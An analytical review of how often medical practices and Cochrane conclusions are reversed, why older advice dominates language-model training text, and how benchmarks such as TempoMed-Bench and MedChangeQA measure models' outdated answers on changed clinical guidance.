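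A statistically nonsignificant result also doesn't prove that a treatment has no effect. The list includes mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because of a trial with 160,921 participants. Breast cancer deaths were 17% lower in the screened group, with a confidence interval from 34% lower to 4% higher, which includes both a substantial benefit and no benefit. US bodies still differ on breast cancer screening, so a model that recommends mammograms at 45 is not giving an outdated answer.

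The entry on nicotine patches in pregnancy is also doubtful. In the trial, 9.4% of women given patches stopped smoking, compared with 7.6% of those given a placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. A 2015 Cochrane review found that nicotine replacement raised quitting rates in late pregnancy by about 40%, but it found no benefit over placebo when it excluded trials without a placebo group, which were potentially biased.

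Herrera-Perez and colleagues anticipated such disagreements. They relied on the trial investigators' own view of whether a result was positive, and they published the full list so that others could reclassify entries. Anyone using the list to predict outdated answers would also need to check whether and when guideline bodies changed their advice after each trial.

### From tested practices to all practices

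Researchers seldom pay for a large trial of a practice nobody doubts. If they mostly test practices that already look suspect, the failure rate will be higher among tested practices than among all practices.

If ineffective practices are more likely to be tested, the failure rate in trials could be much higher than the share of all established practices that are ineffective. Let *p* be that share, and let *k* be the probability that an ineffective practice is tested divided by the probability that an effective one is. If trials always give the right answer, the odds that a tested practice fails are *k* × *p* / (1 − *p*). Prasad's 40.2% corresponds to odds of 0.67, so *p* is 40% if *k* = 1 (no selection), 25% if *k* = 2, 12% if *k* = 5, and 6% if *k* = 10. None of the reviews measured *k*, so the same count is compatible with very different values of *p*.

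Journal editors also influence the selection by deciding which trials to publish, as Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge. But selection can also hide reversals, because companies have little reason to fund a trial that might discredit a product they already sell. Industry alone paid for only 9% of the trials behind the 396 reversals, whereas industry-funded studies made up 35% to 49% of those registered on ClinicalTrials.gov between 2006 and 2014. Some ineffective drugs may stay in use because nobody who could fund a trial wants to do so.

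The research teams differ in how far they generalize. Herrera-Perez and colleagues call their work "fundamentally descriptive" and offer the list to help doctors abandon particular practices. They defend their broad definition by arguing that even an occasional practice is hard to stop once doctors adopt it. Prasad and colleagues conclude that reversal is common across all classes of medical practice, which is fair if they mean the practices that researchers tested.

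Haslam and colleagues suggest that most cancer practices in use have evidence behind them, because reversals were only 4% of the oncology trials. The percentage can't support that, because two-thirds of those trials tested new practices, which could not have produced a reversal, and practices that nobody tested are not counted at all. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) treats contradicted and unproven practices as separate categories, and a low count of contradicted practices doesn't show how many are unproven.

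### How often Cochrane reviews change their conclusions

Updated systematic reviews partly avoid this selection. Cochrane's policy in the early 2000s was to update every review every two years, whether or not anyone doubted its conclusion, although authors often missed the deadline.

Vladika and colleagues write that 20% to 30% of Cochrane reviews change their conclusions over time. They cite a three-page article by Hughes, van Wely and Farquhar (2012), *Cochrane reviews in perspective*, and a 2022 study by Babić and colleagues. The 2022 study is an odd source for a general rate. According to its abstract, as reproduced in Pakenham-Walsh (2022), *When is the evidence conclusive?*, it examined 40 reviews that Cochrane had declared stable or closed and asked why Cochrane considered their evidence conclusive.

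Direct counts range more widely, from 4% to 33%. For the oldest, *Investing in updating* (2005), French, McDonald and colleagues compared Cochrane reviews from 1998 with their 2002 versions. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed reviews from their publication in 2010 until June 2017. Bashir, Surian and Dunn studied updates from late 2016 and 2017 in *An empirically defined decision tree to predict systematic reviews at risk*. Vladika and colleagues compared successive versions of every Cochrane review that had more than one, to build the benchmark on which they later tested language models.

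| Reviews compared | What counted as a change | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| 204 reviews from 2010, updated by 2017, with pooled results for the main outcome | A different conclusion | 8 (4%) |
| 254 reviews updated between 1998 and 2002 | A difference in the substance of the conclusions | 23 (9%) |
| The 137 of those 254 that gained new studies | The same | 23 (17%) |
| 63 updates from 2016 and 2017 that gained new trials | A main result gained or lost statistical significance | 20 (32%) |
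| 1,535 questions with two or more versions | A different verdict: supported, refuted or not enough information | 512 (33%) |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of denominator. Many updates add no new trials, so they are unlikely to change the conclusion. Questions in the last row also averaged almost three versions each, which gave their conclusions more chances to change.

French and colleagues found that 9% of reviews changed their conclusions over four years, or about 2.4% a year. Shojania's team found signals that a review needed updating at a rate of 12.6% a year. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that most such signals don't lead to a new conclusion. In French's data, too, only four of the 11 reviews whose main result gained or lost significance changed their conclusion.

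The direction of change matters more for a language model. Before the change, Vladika's 512 questions had 152 verdicts of supported, 123 of refuted and 237 of not enough information. Afterwards the numbers were 221, 131 and 160. The verdict changed on every question, so all 237 uncertain ones moved to a definite answer, and all 160 that ended up uncertain had started with one. The other 115 switched between supported and refuted.

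Of the changes, 46% settled an open question, 31% turned a definite answer into an uncertain one, and 22% replaced an answer with its opposite. These reversals affected 7.5% of the 1,535 questions. A model that had learned only the older review would most often err by being too cautious, which is a milder failure than recommending something that doesn't work.

### Features of practices that are likely to fall

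According to Qureshi's account of Prasad's examples, doctors adopted many later-reversed practices on weak evidence because prominent colleagues supported them and the biological mechanism seemed convincing. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* gives the example of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Stopping the extra beats seemed sensible, but the treatment turned out to be ineffective or harmful.

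Another warning sign is that doctors have extended a treatment from one group of patients to another. Guidelines recommended the antidepressant mirtazapine for depression at any age, yet in a 2011 trial neither it nor sertraline, another antidepressant, did better than placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease. Relying on small early trials is also risky. US regulators gave olaratumab, a drug for cancers called sarcomas, accelerated approval in 2016 after a small phase II trial. In 2019 a phase III trial showed no survival benefit, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

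Grades of evidence partly indicate how stable a conclusion is, mainly at the top of the scale. Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, compared Cochrane meta-analyses before and after new trials. High-certainty results were stable, but moderate-certainty results may be as unstable as lower-certainty ones, much as with the class I cardiology recommendations. *The reversal of cardiology practices* reports that only 11% of US cardiology guideline recommendations have the top level of evidence, so a forecast that flagged everything below that level as likely to change would flag the other 89%.

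Bashir and colleagues tried to predict more precisely which reviews' conclusions would change by training a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no splits, on the 63 updates in the table. Using only the size of the original review and the time since its search, the tree identified 70% of the changed conclusions. Of the reviews it flagged, 40% had changed conclusions, a small gain over the 32% expected from flagging reviews at random.

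The tree did much better, at 90% and 60%, when it also used completeness, the original review's participants as a share of all participants in the update. The reviews most at risk had a completeness of 13.5% or less, fewer than 23 trials and more than 53 months since the last search. The tree learned from only 20 changed conclusions, so those exact thresholds may not hold elsewhere. Completeness is still practical because researchers can estimate it by counting the participants in newer trials, without redoing the review.

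## Counts of training text: why older conclusions outnumber newer ones

When a trial overturns a medical practice, the text that recommended the practice stays online. Doctors had used the reversed cancer practices in Haslam's review for a median of nine years, long enough for the old advice to appear in many papers, textbooks, patient leaflets and news stories. A model trained soon after such a trial learns from far more text supporting the old view than the new one. Researchers have counted parts of this imbalance in training data and in the scientific literature.

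### How the old view gets ahead

After a favorable study appears, later papers cite it in their introductions. Guidelines adopt its claim, textbooks repeat it, and hospitals and health websites rewrite it for patients. Most of these writers have no reason to reassess the evidence. When one or two trials later begin to reverse the claim, all of this text already exists, and almost nothing has been written about the reversal.

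A simple calculation shows how long the old view can stay ahead. Suppose people write the same amount about a practice every year. For *T* years, all of it is favorable. After the reversal, a share *s* of the new text gives the new view and the rest gives the old one. The new view then catches up in total text *T* / (2*s* − 1) years after the reversal. With *T* = 9 and *s* = 80%, that takes 15 years. If *s* stays at 50% or below, the new view never catches up. Real totals can shift faster, because a surprising trial attracts attention and the amount of text on the web keeps growing.

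Stents for stable angina are an example. Stable angina is chest pain during exertion, caused by a narrowed artery that limits the blood supply to the heart. Cardiologists open the artery with a small mesh tube called a stent, and for years many expected this to prevent heart attacks as well as relieve pain. In 2007 the COURAGE trial found that adding stenting to drug treatment did not reduce deaths or heart attacks. ISCHEMIA, a larger trial published in 2020, found no such benefit from early procedures either. Stents can still relieve the pain, so only part of the old advice is outdated.

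In *Behind the Magic*, an essay in Sensible Medicine, the student Alex Knapp writes that papers supporting stents still outnumbered those against them in the years just after COURAGE. Knapp is discussing tools that retrieve papers by their similarity to a question, but a model trained in those years would have had the same imbalance in its training text. The essay gives no count of the papers, so evidence of the imbalance's size has to come from other cases.

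### Mentions of Cochrane reviews in Dolma

Vladika and colleagues searched Dolma, an open training corpus of about 3 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), for the title of every Cochrane review in their dataset, which covers 2000 to January 2024. About 81% of Dolma comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 2% from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. They used Infini-gram, a tool that counts exact strings in very large corpora, and calculated the mean and median number of hits for each publication year. Both fall almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest.

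The team attributes the decline to older reviews having had more time to spread through the web. Even if every review gained mentions at the same yearly rate, newer reviews would still have fewer mentions.

A page can match the search without endorsing the review, because the hit can come from a reference list, a copy of the abstract, or an explanation that the review is out of date. The search also misses news stories and leaflets that give a review's conclusion without its title, and these may be the texts that most resemble an ordinary person's question.

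The method also can't compare old and new answers to the same question. Cochrane usually keeps a review's title when updating it, so a title search doesn't separate the 2011 review of antibiotics for children's urinary infections from its 2019 successor. Nearly three-quarters of the reviews in the dataset have only one version. The decline therefore shows that Dolma contains more mentions of older reviews than of newer ones, mostly on different questions. The same process would tend to make superseded conclusions outnumber their replacements, but these counts don't show that it does.

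Inferring a model's answers from these counts is also uncertain. Vladika and colleagues treat Dolma as OLMo 2's training corpus, but *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) names two other collections, olmo-mix and dolmino-mix. And OLMo 2 scored slightly better against the newest Cochrane verdicts than against the outdated ones.

### Separating age from the amount of text

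Old claims differ from new ones in more than the amount of text about them, so it helps to compare items of the same age. *KoAGE* (2026) does this with newly coined Korean words. Words that were at least five years old at a model's cutoff appeared in a median of 14 documents, compared with 6 for words up to a year old. Among words of the same age, models were more accurate on those mentioned more often.

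*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in programming. Models did worse on functions that had changed in newer versions of a software library, and nearness to the training cutoff did not explain the drop. A likely reason is that programmers had written less code for those versions by the time of training.

Being older doesn't help a claim that people have stopped discussing. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "forgotten past" of historical facts that get little attention on the modern web, and models do badly on these too.

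A large amount of older text may also make the old answer a model's default even when the model has learned the new one. Vietnam redrew its administrative map in 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested whether models knew about the changes. When asked about units absorbed in the reform, without a date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer 89% to 100% of the time. Many models that seemed outdated when asked a plain question did know about the change when the question named the reform. The study suggests abundant older text and lagging training cutoffs as possible causes, but it did not measure training data.

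### Refuted claims in later papers

The calculation above depends on *s*, the share of new text that gives the new view. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) provides the data to estimate *s* for one famous reversal. In 1993, two observational studies linked vitamin E supplements to about 40% fewer cardiovascular events. In January 2000, HOPE, a large randomized trial, found no benefit, and a meta-analysis in late 2004 found that high doses slightly increased the risk of death.

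The team sampled articles that cited either of the 1993 studies and rated each as favorable, equivocal or unfavorable towards vitamin E. They took every third citing article from 1997, every second one from 2001 and all of them from 2005, so multiplying the 1997 counts by three and the 2001 counts by two gives rough totals for those years.

| Year | Favorable in the sample | Unfavorable in the sample | Estimated favorable total | Estimated unfavorable total |
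|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 41 of 53 (77%) | 1 (2%) | 123 | 3 |
| 2001 | 32 of 56 (57%) | 8 (14%) | 64 | 16 |
| 2005 | 28 of 56 (50%) | 19 (34%) | 28 | 19 |

Across the three years, favorable articles outnumbered unfavorable ones by almost six to one. Five years after HOPE, most articles that took a side were still favorable. On these figures, *s* was about 40%, so the new view would never have caught up.

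That estimate is too pessimistic for the literature as a whole. Tatsioni and colleagues point out that authors who cite the original studies are more likely to defend them. The team therefore took a separate sample of 2005 articles that cited HOPE, of which 41.4% were unfavorable.

Authors also cited the 1993 studies less often. By 2006, annual citations had fallen to 20% of their peak, while other articles from the same journal and year still received 55% of their 1997 citations. Much of the correction therefore consisted of no longer mentioning the studies. This helps people who read current journals, but it leaves the old text in a training corpus without adding any that states the new view.

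The same team looked at two other refuted claims in 2006. A decade after large trials had contradicted the claim that beta-carotene protects against cancer, 62.5% of articles citing the main paper that proposed it were still favorable. Two years after trials had contradicted the claim that estrogen protects against Alzheimer's disease, 61.7% were still favorable. All of the beta-carotene citations and 96% of the estrogen ones appeared in specialty journals. The favorable beta-carotene articles did not consider the contradicting evidence, which suggests that their authors were repeating a familiar claim rather than defending it.

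### Retracted papers

Even after a journal formally retracts a paper, much of the old text stays in circulation. Hsiao and Schneider (2021) searched open-access biomedical papers and found about 13,000 citations to papers that had already been retracted, according to *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis*. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) reports that only 5.4% of the citing passages mentioned the retraction.

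Researchers disagree on how much a retraction reduces citations. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found that about 30% of the cited papers had more citations after retraction than before, and suggested that retraction made no difference. But a paper retracted soon after publication has had little time to gain citations before then, which could explain that result. *Continued use of retracted papers* describes a comparison over equal periods before and after retraction, in which citations fell for 240 of 250 papers. *Self-correction in science* found that retraction cut citations by more than half.

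According to the last of these studies, a failed replication also seems to reduce citations much less than a retraction does, if at all. Most medical reversals resemble a failed replication, because the original paper stays in the journal without a warning. Old text about a reversed practice may therefore persist more than old text about a retracted paper.

Corrections are more effective for well-known findings. In *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) matched 5,256 retracted papers with others from the same journal, year and field that had the same number of citations. The most cited papers lost the most citations after retraction. They generally lost a larger proportion too, although some of those differences could be due to chance. Their retractions also attracted more online attention. There is more old text repeating a famous claim, but news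 of its failure also spreads further, so a forecast based only on the amount of old text would overstate the risk of error for famous reversals.

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched the training corpus peS2o, the scientific part of Dolma, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The corpus contained about 12,200 of them, including nearly half of those in health and biology. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction.

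Not all of these papers are wrong. The retraction notices cite errors or unreliable results for 27% of the matches and plagiarism for 11%, and a plagiarised finding can be correct. Gracia also found no direct link from training data to output in a test on EU law, where a model trained on legal text with uncorrected errors was no more likely than its base model to prefer the erroneous wording.

### Why one stated cutoff can mislead

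If old copies dominate the training text, a model's knowledge of a subject can be years older than its stated cutoff. *Dated Data* measured this lag with 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, using a version of each from every month between April 2016 and April 2023. The training data of RedPajama, an open model, included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model best predicted the versions from mid-2019. When the researchers searched the training data for text resembling these pages, over 80% of the matches came from versions older than 2023.

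Older conclusions outnumber newer ones partly because new web crawls contain a lot of old text. A crawl date records when software collected a page, and *DatedGPT* (2026) points out that a page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s. The other reason is that developers' software for deleting repeated documents misses copies with small differences, such as extra spaces or changed citation numbers. The developers of one corpus excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies of its articles still got in through other sites.

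The number of copies of a document affected which date the models matched. The Pile, an older open corpus, contains a Wikipedia copy from March 2020 that its developers deliberately included three times, and models trained on it match that month closely. Models trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats match an earlier date. This is better evidence for the text-volume mechanism than the Dolma counts, because the two versions of the Pile had the same sources and differed mainly in how often documents appeared. It also suggests that developers could strengthen current guidance in a model by repeating it in the training data.

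Newer models show the same lag. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the method to five Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models whose training data ends in December 2023. The best-matching Wikipedia versions dated from September 2018 to November 2020, 37 to 63 months before the cutoff. The original test pages stop in April 2023, but that explains at most eight months of the gap.

These models had nevertheless learned from later text. The team gave them openings such as "In 2019 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb with that of a present or future one. Across 13 models, the first year for which present and future forms became more likely than past ones was, on average, within ten months of the training cutoff. A model's verb tenses can therefore reflect the end of its training data while its encyclopedic text still fits a version several years older. Stating a different year in the prompt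 usually changed the year the model gave as current, but changed the year implied by its verbs in only 1.7% of attempts.

Pęzik and colleagues tested models with news questions and found several gaps between stated and measured cutoffs. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a declared cutoff of July 2024, but its accuracy dropped for news from September 2023. Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't help, since its answer was September 2021.

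The two-step decline in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy is common. Five models from four developers (Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Moonshot) had their first drop within the same eight days of February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such steps reflect separate training phases. Four companies are unlikely to have ended a phase in the same week, so the drops probably have a common cause, such as the same source of web text or a change in the difficulty of the questions.

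The amount of text about the new version of a clinical guideline, compared with the old one, may therefore be a better guide to what a model learned than the model's stated training cutoff.

### Models trained on text from earlier models

Some of the text people now publish comes from language models. If a model repeats outdated advice and that answer enters the next model's training data, the old view gains new copies after experts have abandoned it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) studies this feedback loop and distinguishes lost knowledge, where a copy leaves out a fact that is still true, from outdated knowledge, where an accurate copy preserves a fact that has since changed.

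Le's equation follows a chain of models in which each generation learns partly from new human text and partly from the output of the previous model. Let *q* be the share of facts that a model has right. Let φ be the chance that new human text supplies a fact, σ the chance that model-written text passes it on, and *u* the share of facts that change between generations. Then:

next *q* = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − *u*) × *q*

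A model has a fact right if human text supplies it, or if the previous model had it right and passed it on and the fact has not changed since. A second equation tracks outdated facts. With φ = 0.3 and σ = 0.9, for example, a chain in an unchanging world settles at 81% correct and 19% lost. If 10% of facts change in each generation, it settles at 69% correct, 12% outdated and 19% lost.

Le tested the idea by running the language model OPT-125m through chains of ten generations. The training text described 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities, and some of them moved to another city between generations. In "restart" chains, every generation began from the same original parameters, while in "inherit" chains each generation began from the previous one's parameters. The table gives the results when 30% of the training text was new and accurate and the previous model had written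 the rest.

| Facts that change per generation | Restart: correct | Restart: outdated | Inherit: correct | Inherit: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Outdated answers became more common as facts changed faster, as the forecasting claim predicts. Chains that received only new text gave outdated answers for at most 3% of people. If a generation lasted a year, the Spanish recommendations' rate of 6.3% a year would fall between the second and third rows.

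Inheriting parameters preserved more true facts and more false ones. Updating an existing model instead of training a new one would be closer to the inherit design.

The kind of change also mattered. In separate experiments, Le changed the topic of the training text over time without contradicting earlier text, and this did little extra damage. The same should hold for guideline revisions that only add a recommendation.

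Le then models the people who write the new text. They can ask a model instead of finding something out themselves, and they do so until the two options are equally good. The model's accuracy then settles at 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of finding out as a fraction of the value of a correct answer. At *c* = 0.3, accuracy settles at 70%, or at about 93% if people can check each answer at a cost of 0.05 and correct the wrong ones. This part is theory and simulation, and Le did not test it with real users.

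The experiments are also far from medical practice. OPT-125m has 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The facts are synthetic, with one city per person, a fixed set of sentence patterns and the same chance of change for everyone. Real medical facts depend on one another and change unevenly. In the chains with feedback, model-written text made up 50% to 90% of the training data. The size of the effect on a commercial model would depend on the share in its own data, which Le did not measure.

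## Closed-book tests: what models answer after guidance has changed

Closed-book tests give some support to two different predictions about accuracy on changed guidance. The first is that accuracy stays level for changes made before the training cutoff and then drops sharply, as it would if a model knew every recommendation issued before the cutoff and none issued after it. The second is based on the counts of training text, which suggest that text about a new recommendation builds up over years. Accuracy should therefore already be lower for changes made shortly before the cutoff, and there may be little further drop at the cutoff itself.

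### A sharp difference between older and newer models

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* (2025) tests OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models on 363 multiple-choice questions. The questions are based on differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose knowledge cutoffs came before June 2023, did significantly worse than the models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B all scored above 90%.

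The study concludes that accuracy depends on the dates covered by the training data, not just on model size. But the newer models are also generally more capable, and Llama 3.3 70B has more than five times as many parameters as Llama 2 13B. Questions about recommendations that stayed the same in both versions would help separate the effect of training dates from that of general capability. If the older models also did badly on those questions, their cutoffs could not be the whole reason.

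The result also can't show whether knowledge drops suddenly or fades over several years. All the questions come from one pair of guideline versions, and the models fall into two groups, one on each side of June 2023. With only two groups, either pattern would look like a step.

### A gradual decline within each model

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, cover many more topics. They collected 23,195 articles that looked like guidelines from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. From these they built 3,411 sequences of guidelines, each from one organisation on one topic. A language model extracted direct contradictions between the newest version and an older one wherever the full text of both was available, and a second model checked them. Each of the 721 contradictions that remained became a question in TempoMed-Bench.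 The newer guidelines date from 2008 to 2026.

Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible distractors that match neither, and "I don't know". The team asked every question with the options in three different orders, because models tend to favor options in certain positions.

When the team grouped the questions by the year of the newer guideline, accuracy fell roughly linearly from earlier to later years, with no sharp drop at the models' training cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, which would fit the Dolma counts.

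Vladika and colleagues found a similar decline with a different kind of source. They asked eight models 16,501 questions based on Cochrane reviews, and the average score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any earlier year. They put all the models' cutoffs in 2023, so the cutoffs can't explain a decline that began six years earlier.

### How both results can be right

The COVID-19 study asks different models the same questions, so differences in the models' capability can distort its result. TempoMed-Bench asks the same model different questions for each year, so differences in the questions' difficulty can distort its trend. For example, recent guidelines may contain recommendations for smaller groups of patients, and questions about these would be harder regardless of when the guidelines were published.

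Averaging over hundreds of topics also smooths out steps. Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly if it has learned the change and 45% if it has not, and that it has learned 90% of the changes made ten years before its cutoff and 60% of those made in the year before the cutoff. It may also have learned 20% of the changes made in the year after, because the trials behind them had already appeared. Its accuracy for these three years would be 81%, 69% and 53%.

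In this example, the model's accuracy drops by 16 percentage points at the cutoff. TempoMed-Bench averages 38 questions per year, so each yearly figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 points. A real drop of that size could easily be mistaken for part of a steady decline.

The cutoff is also blurred, because guidelines lag behind the trials that support them. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring facts, each phrased in three ways. Some answers were current, some were several years old and others were invented.

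COVID-19 treatment is where a step would be easiest to see, since most guideline changes attract far less writing.

### What models choose when they are wrong

TempoMed-Bench separates outdated answers from other errors because its distractors show how often a model picks a wrong option for other reasons. The table covers six of the 14 models.

| Model | Current | Outdated | Either distractor | "I don't know" | No valid answer |
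|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation about ten times as often as the average distractor. When it answered wrongly, it picked the outdated option 84% of the time, compared with 55% for the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. An even spread across the three wrong options would give 33%. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them come from older guidance. However, the outdated option was once real advice from an expert panel, so it may look more convincing than an invented distractor even to a model that never learned it.

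Accuracy alone can be misleading in these tests. GPT-4o's accuracy was 26 points lower than GPT-5's, mainly because it said "I don't know" so often. When it did choose a recommendation, it chose the current one 83% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5 (80%).

The 15% also applies only to recommendations that have changed. GPT-5's rate of outdated answers to medical questions in general would be lower, because most recommendations stay the same from one version of a guideline to the next.

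Using real revisions matters because a model can't have learned advice that nobody ever gave. An earlier benchmark, *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025), simulated changes to guidelines in 4,290 scenarios and found that seven models had difficulty rejecting the outdated advice. Guan and colleagues point out that its developers made up the outdated versions for the test. A model's acceptance of them is therefore better evidence of how easily it agrees than of how old its knowledge is.

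### Asking for the old guideline by year

If models were simply stuck in the past, they should do well on questions about the past. Guan and colleagues tested this by keeping the same options and asking what the guideline from the older year recommended. The models did much worse, with accuracy between 25% and 54% of their accuracy on current guidance. GPT-5 fell from 79.7% to 37.7%, and GPT-4.1 from 78.1% to 27.4%. (The starting figures are higher than in the table apparently because they leave out answers that chose no recommendation.)

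Guan and colleagues suggest that training may make models forget the older versions. Another possibility is that the models give too little weight to the year in the question. On the same basis, when asked about the current guideline, GPT-5 chose the old recommendation 17% of the time and GPT-4.1 chose it 19% of the time. A model that ignored the year would choose it just as often when asked about the older guideline. Naming the older year raised the rates to 38% and 27%, so both models retain some of the old guidance and can use the date to find it, but they more often give the newer recommendation.

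A third test varied the year more finely. The team took one current and one outdated statement from each of a small group of guidelines (55, judging by the percentages). For every year from 2000 to 2026, they asked whether the latest guideline at the time supported each statement. The correct pattern was to accept the old statement until the year of the update and the new one from then on. GPT-5 did this for two of the 55 pairs, GPT-4.1 for one, and the three smaller models for none.

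A pair's pattern counts as regular only if all 54 answers fit together, and most of the patterns for GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were irregular. Among the regular ones, GPT-5 accepted only the new statement in every year for seven pairs, and only the old statement in every year for none. For GPT-4.1, the numbers were 12 and three. These models seem more likely to apply current guidance to past years than to repeat outdated guidance.

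### Changed Cochrane conclusions

Vladika and colleagues are more pessimistic. Their dataset, MedChangeQA, contains 512 questions on which a Cochrane review changed its verdict. They asked eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Between 32% and 41% of the answers matched the older verdict, and the team takes this as a sign that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge.

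But with three possible answers, a model that guessed at random would match the older verdict 33% of the time. Over 512 questions, random guessing would usually match it between 29% and 37% of the time. Only GPT-4o (39.4%), Mistral 24B (38.7%) and DeepSeek-V3 (40.6%) are clearly above that range.

Even those three could have got there without knowing any of the older reviews. Before the change, "not enough information" was the most common verdict, and afterwards it was "supported". A cautious model will therefore look outdated and a confident one will look current. The extreme cases are models that give the same answer every time:

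| Answer to every question | Matches the older verdict | Matches the latest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Refuted | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| Not enough information | 46.3% | 31.3% |

The same problem affects the team's main measure, the difference between a model's score against the latest verdicts and its score against the older ones. The score is F1, which combines how often a model is right when it gives a particular verdict and what share of the cases with that verdict it finds. The differences ranged from −4.8 points for Qwen 2.5 to +7.4 for Llama 3.3, which matched the latest verdicts better, as did OLMo 2 (+2.9). Always answering "not enough information" would give −5.2, and always answering "supported" would give +4.8. Only Llama 3.3 falls outside that range.

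Vladika and colleagues have other evidence for their reading. They inspected many of the models' explanations by hand and found that references to old studies were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. They also acknowledge that a model can pick the older verdict through faulty reasoning or by misreading the question. But the models scored between 26 and 35 against the latest verdicts, close to the 33 expected from random guessing. They seem to know little about either version of these reviews, so the results are better evidence of ignorance than of outdated knowledge.

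### Settled and recent reversals

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) compared how the same models handle old and new reversals. It used 33 "settled" medical reversals, which happened years before the models' training, and 87 recent ones from around the time of training or later. One recent reversal concerns beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. Doctors used to give them routinely after a heart attack, but guidelines have withdrawn or narrowed their recommendation for patients whose hearts still pump normally.

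The models answered in their own words, and another language model judged whether each answer matched the current advice, the older advice it replaced, or neither. The judge agreed with the final human label on 92.5% of the 200 answers that people also labelled.

| Model | Correct on settled reversals | Correct on recent reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 64% |
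| MedGemma 4B | 88% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% |
| MedGemma 27B | 100% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 90% |

All 12 models did worse on the recent reversals, and the gap was statistically significant for all but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3. Unclear answers also count as wrong, so the error rates on recent reversals are an upper limit on how often each model repeated the outdated advice. They range from 10% for DeepSeek-V3 to 39% for Qwen2.5 7B.

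Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups contain different questions, which weakens the comparison. A reversal that people still cite years later is probably a famous one with a simple message. A recent change may apply only to some patients, as the one for beta-blockers does, which would make it harder to state correctly even for a model trained on text about it.

The table offers some evidence that model size matters as well as the cutoff. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B have the same cutoff, December 2023, but the larger model did ten points better on the recent reversals. The larger Qwen and MedGemma models also beat the smaller ones, by nine and eight points. Each of these differences could be due to chance, but all three favor the larger model. A larger model may have retained more from the few documents that described a new recommendation, or it may have inferred the answer.

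A stronger design would test models trained before and after the same reversal, using questions about the reversal and similarly difficult questions about advice that did not change. If the later models were more accurate only on the reversal, better general ability could not explain the improvement. The COVID-19 study compares models trained before and after a reversal but does not include questions about unchanged advice.

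Newer models make fewer errors, which leaves less to explain. Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 separately in June 2026, and it answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without documents. That is 95% if they asked it all 87 recent ones.

### Guidance that changed in 2026

Late-2026 models still have trouble with the latest changes. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) compared the December 2025 and September 2026 US pages of BMJ Best Practice, an online reference that doctors consult for advice on managing a condition. The publisher had revised 283 topics in that time, 140 of them with a substantive clinical change. The team generated 630 patient descriptions from these changes and asked seven of Google's Gemini models, the newest of which was Gemini 3.8 Flash, for a management plan.

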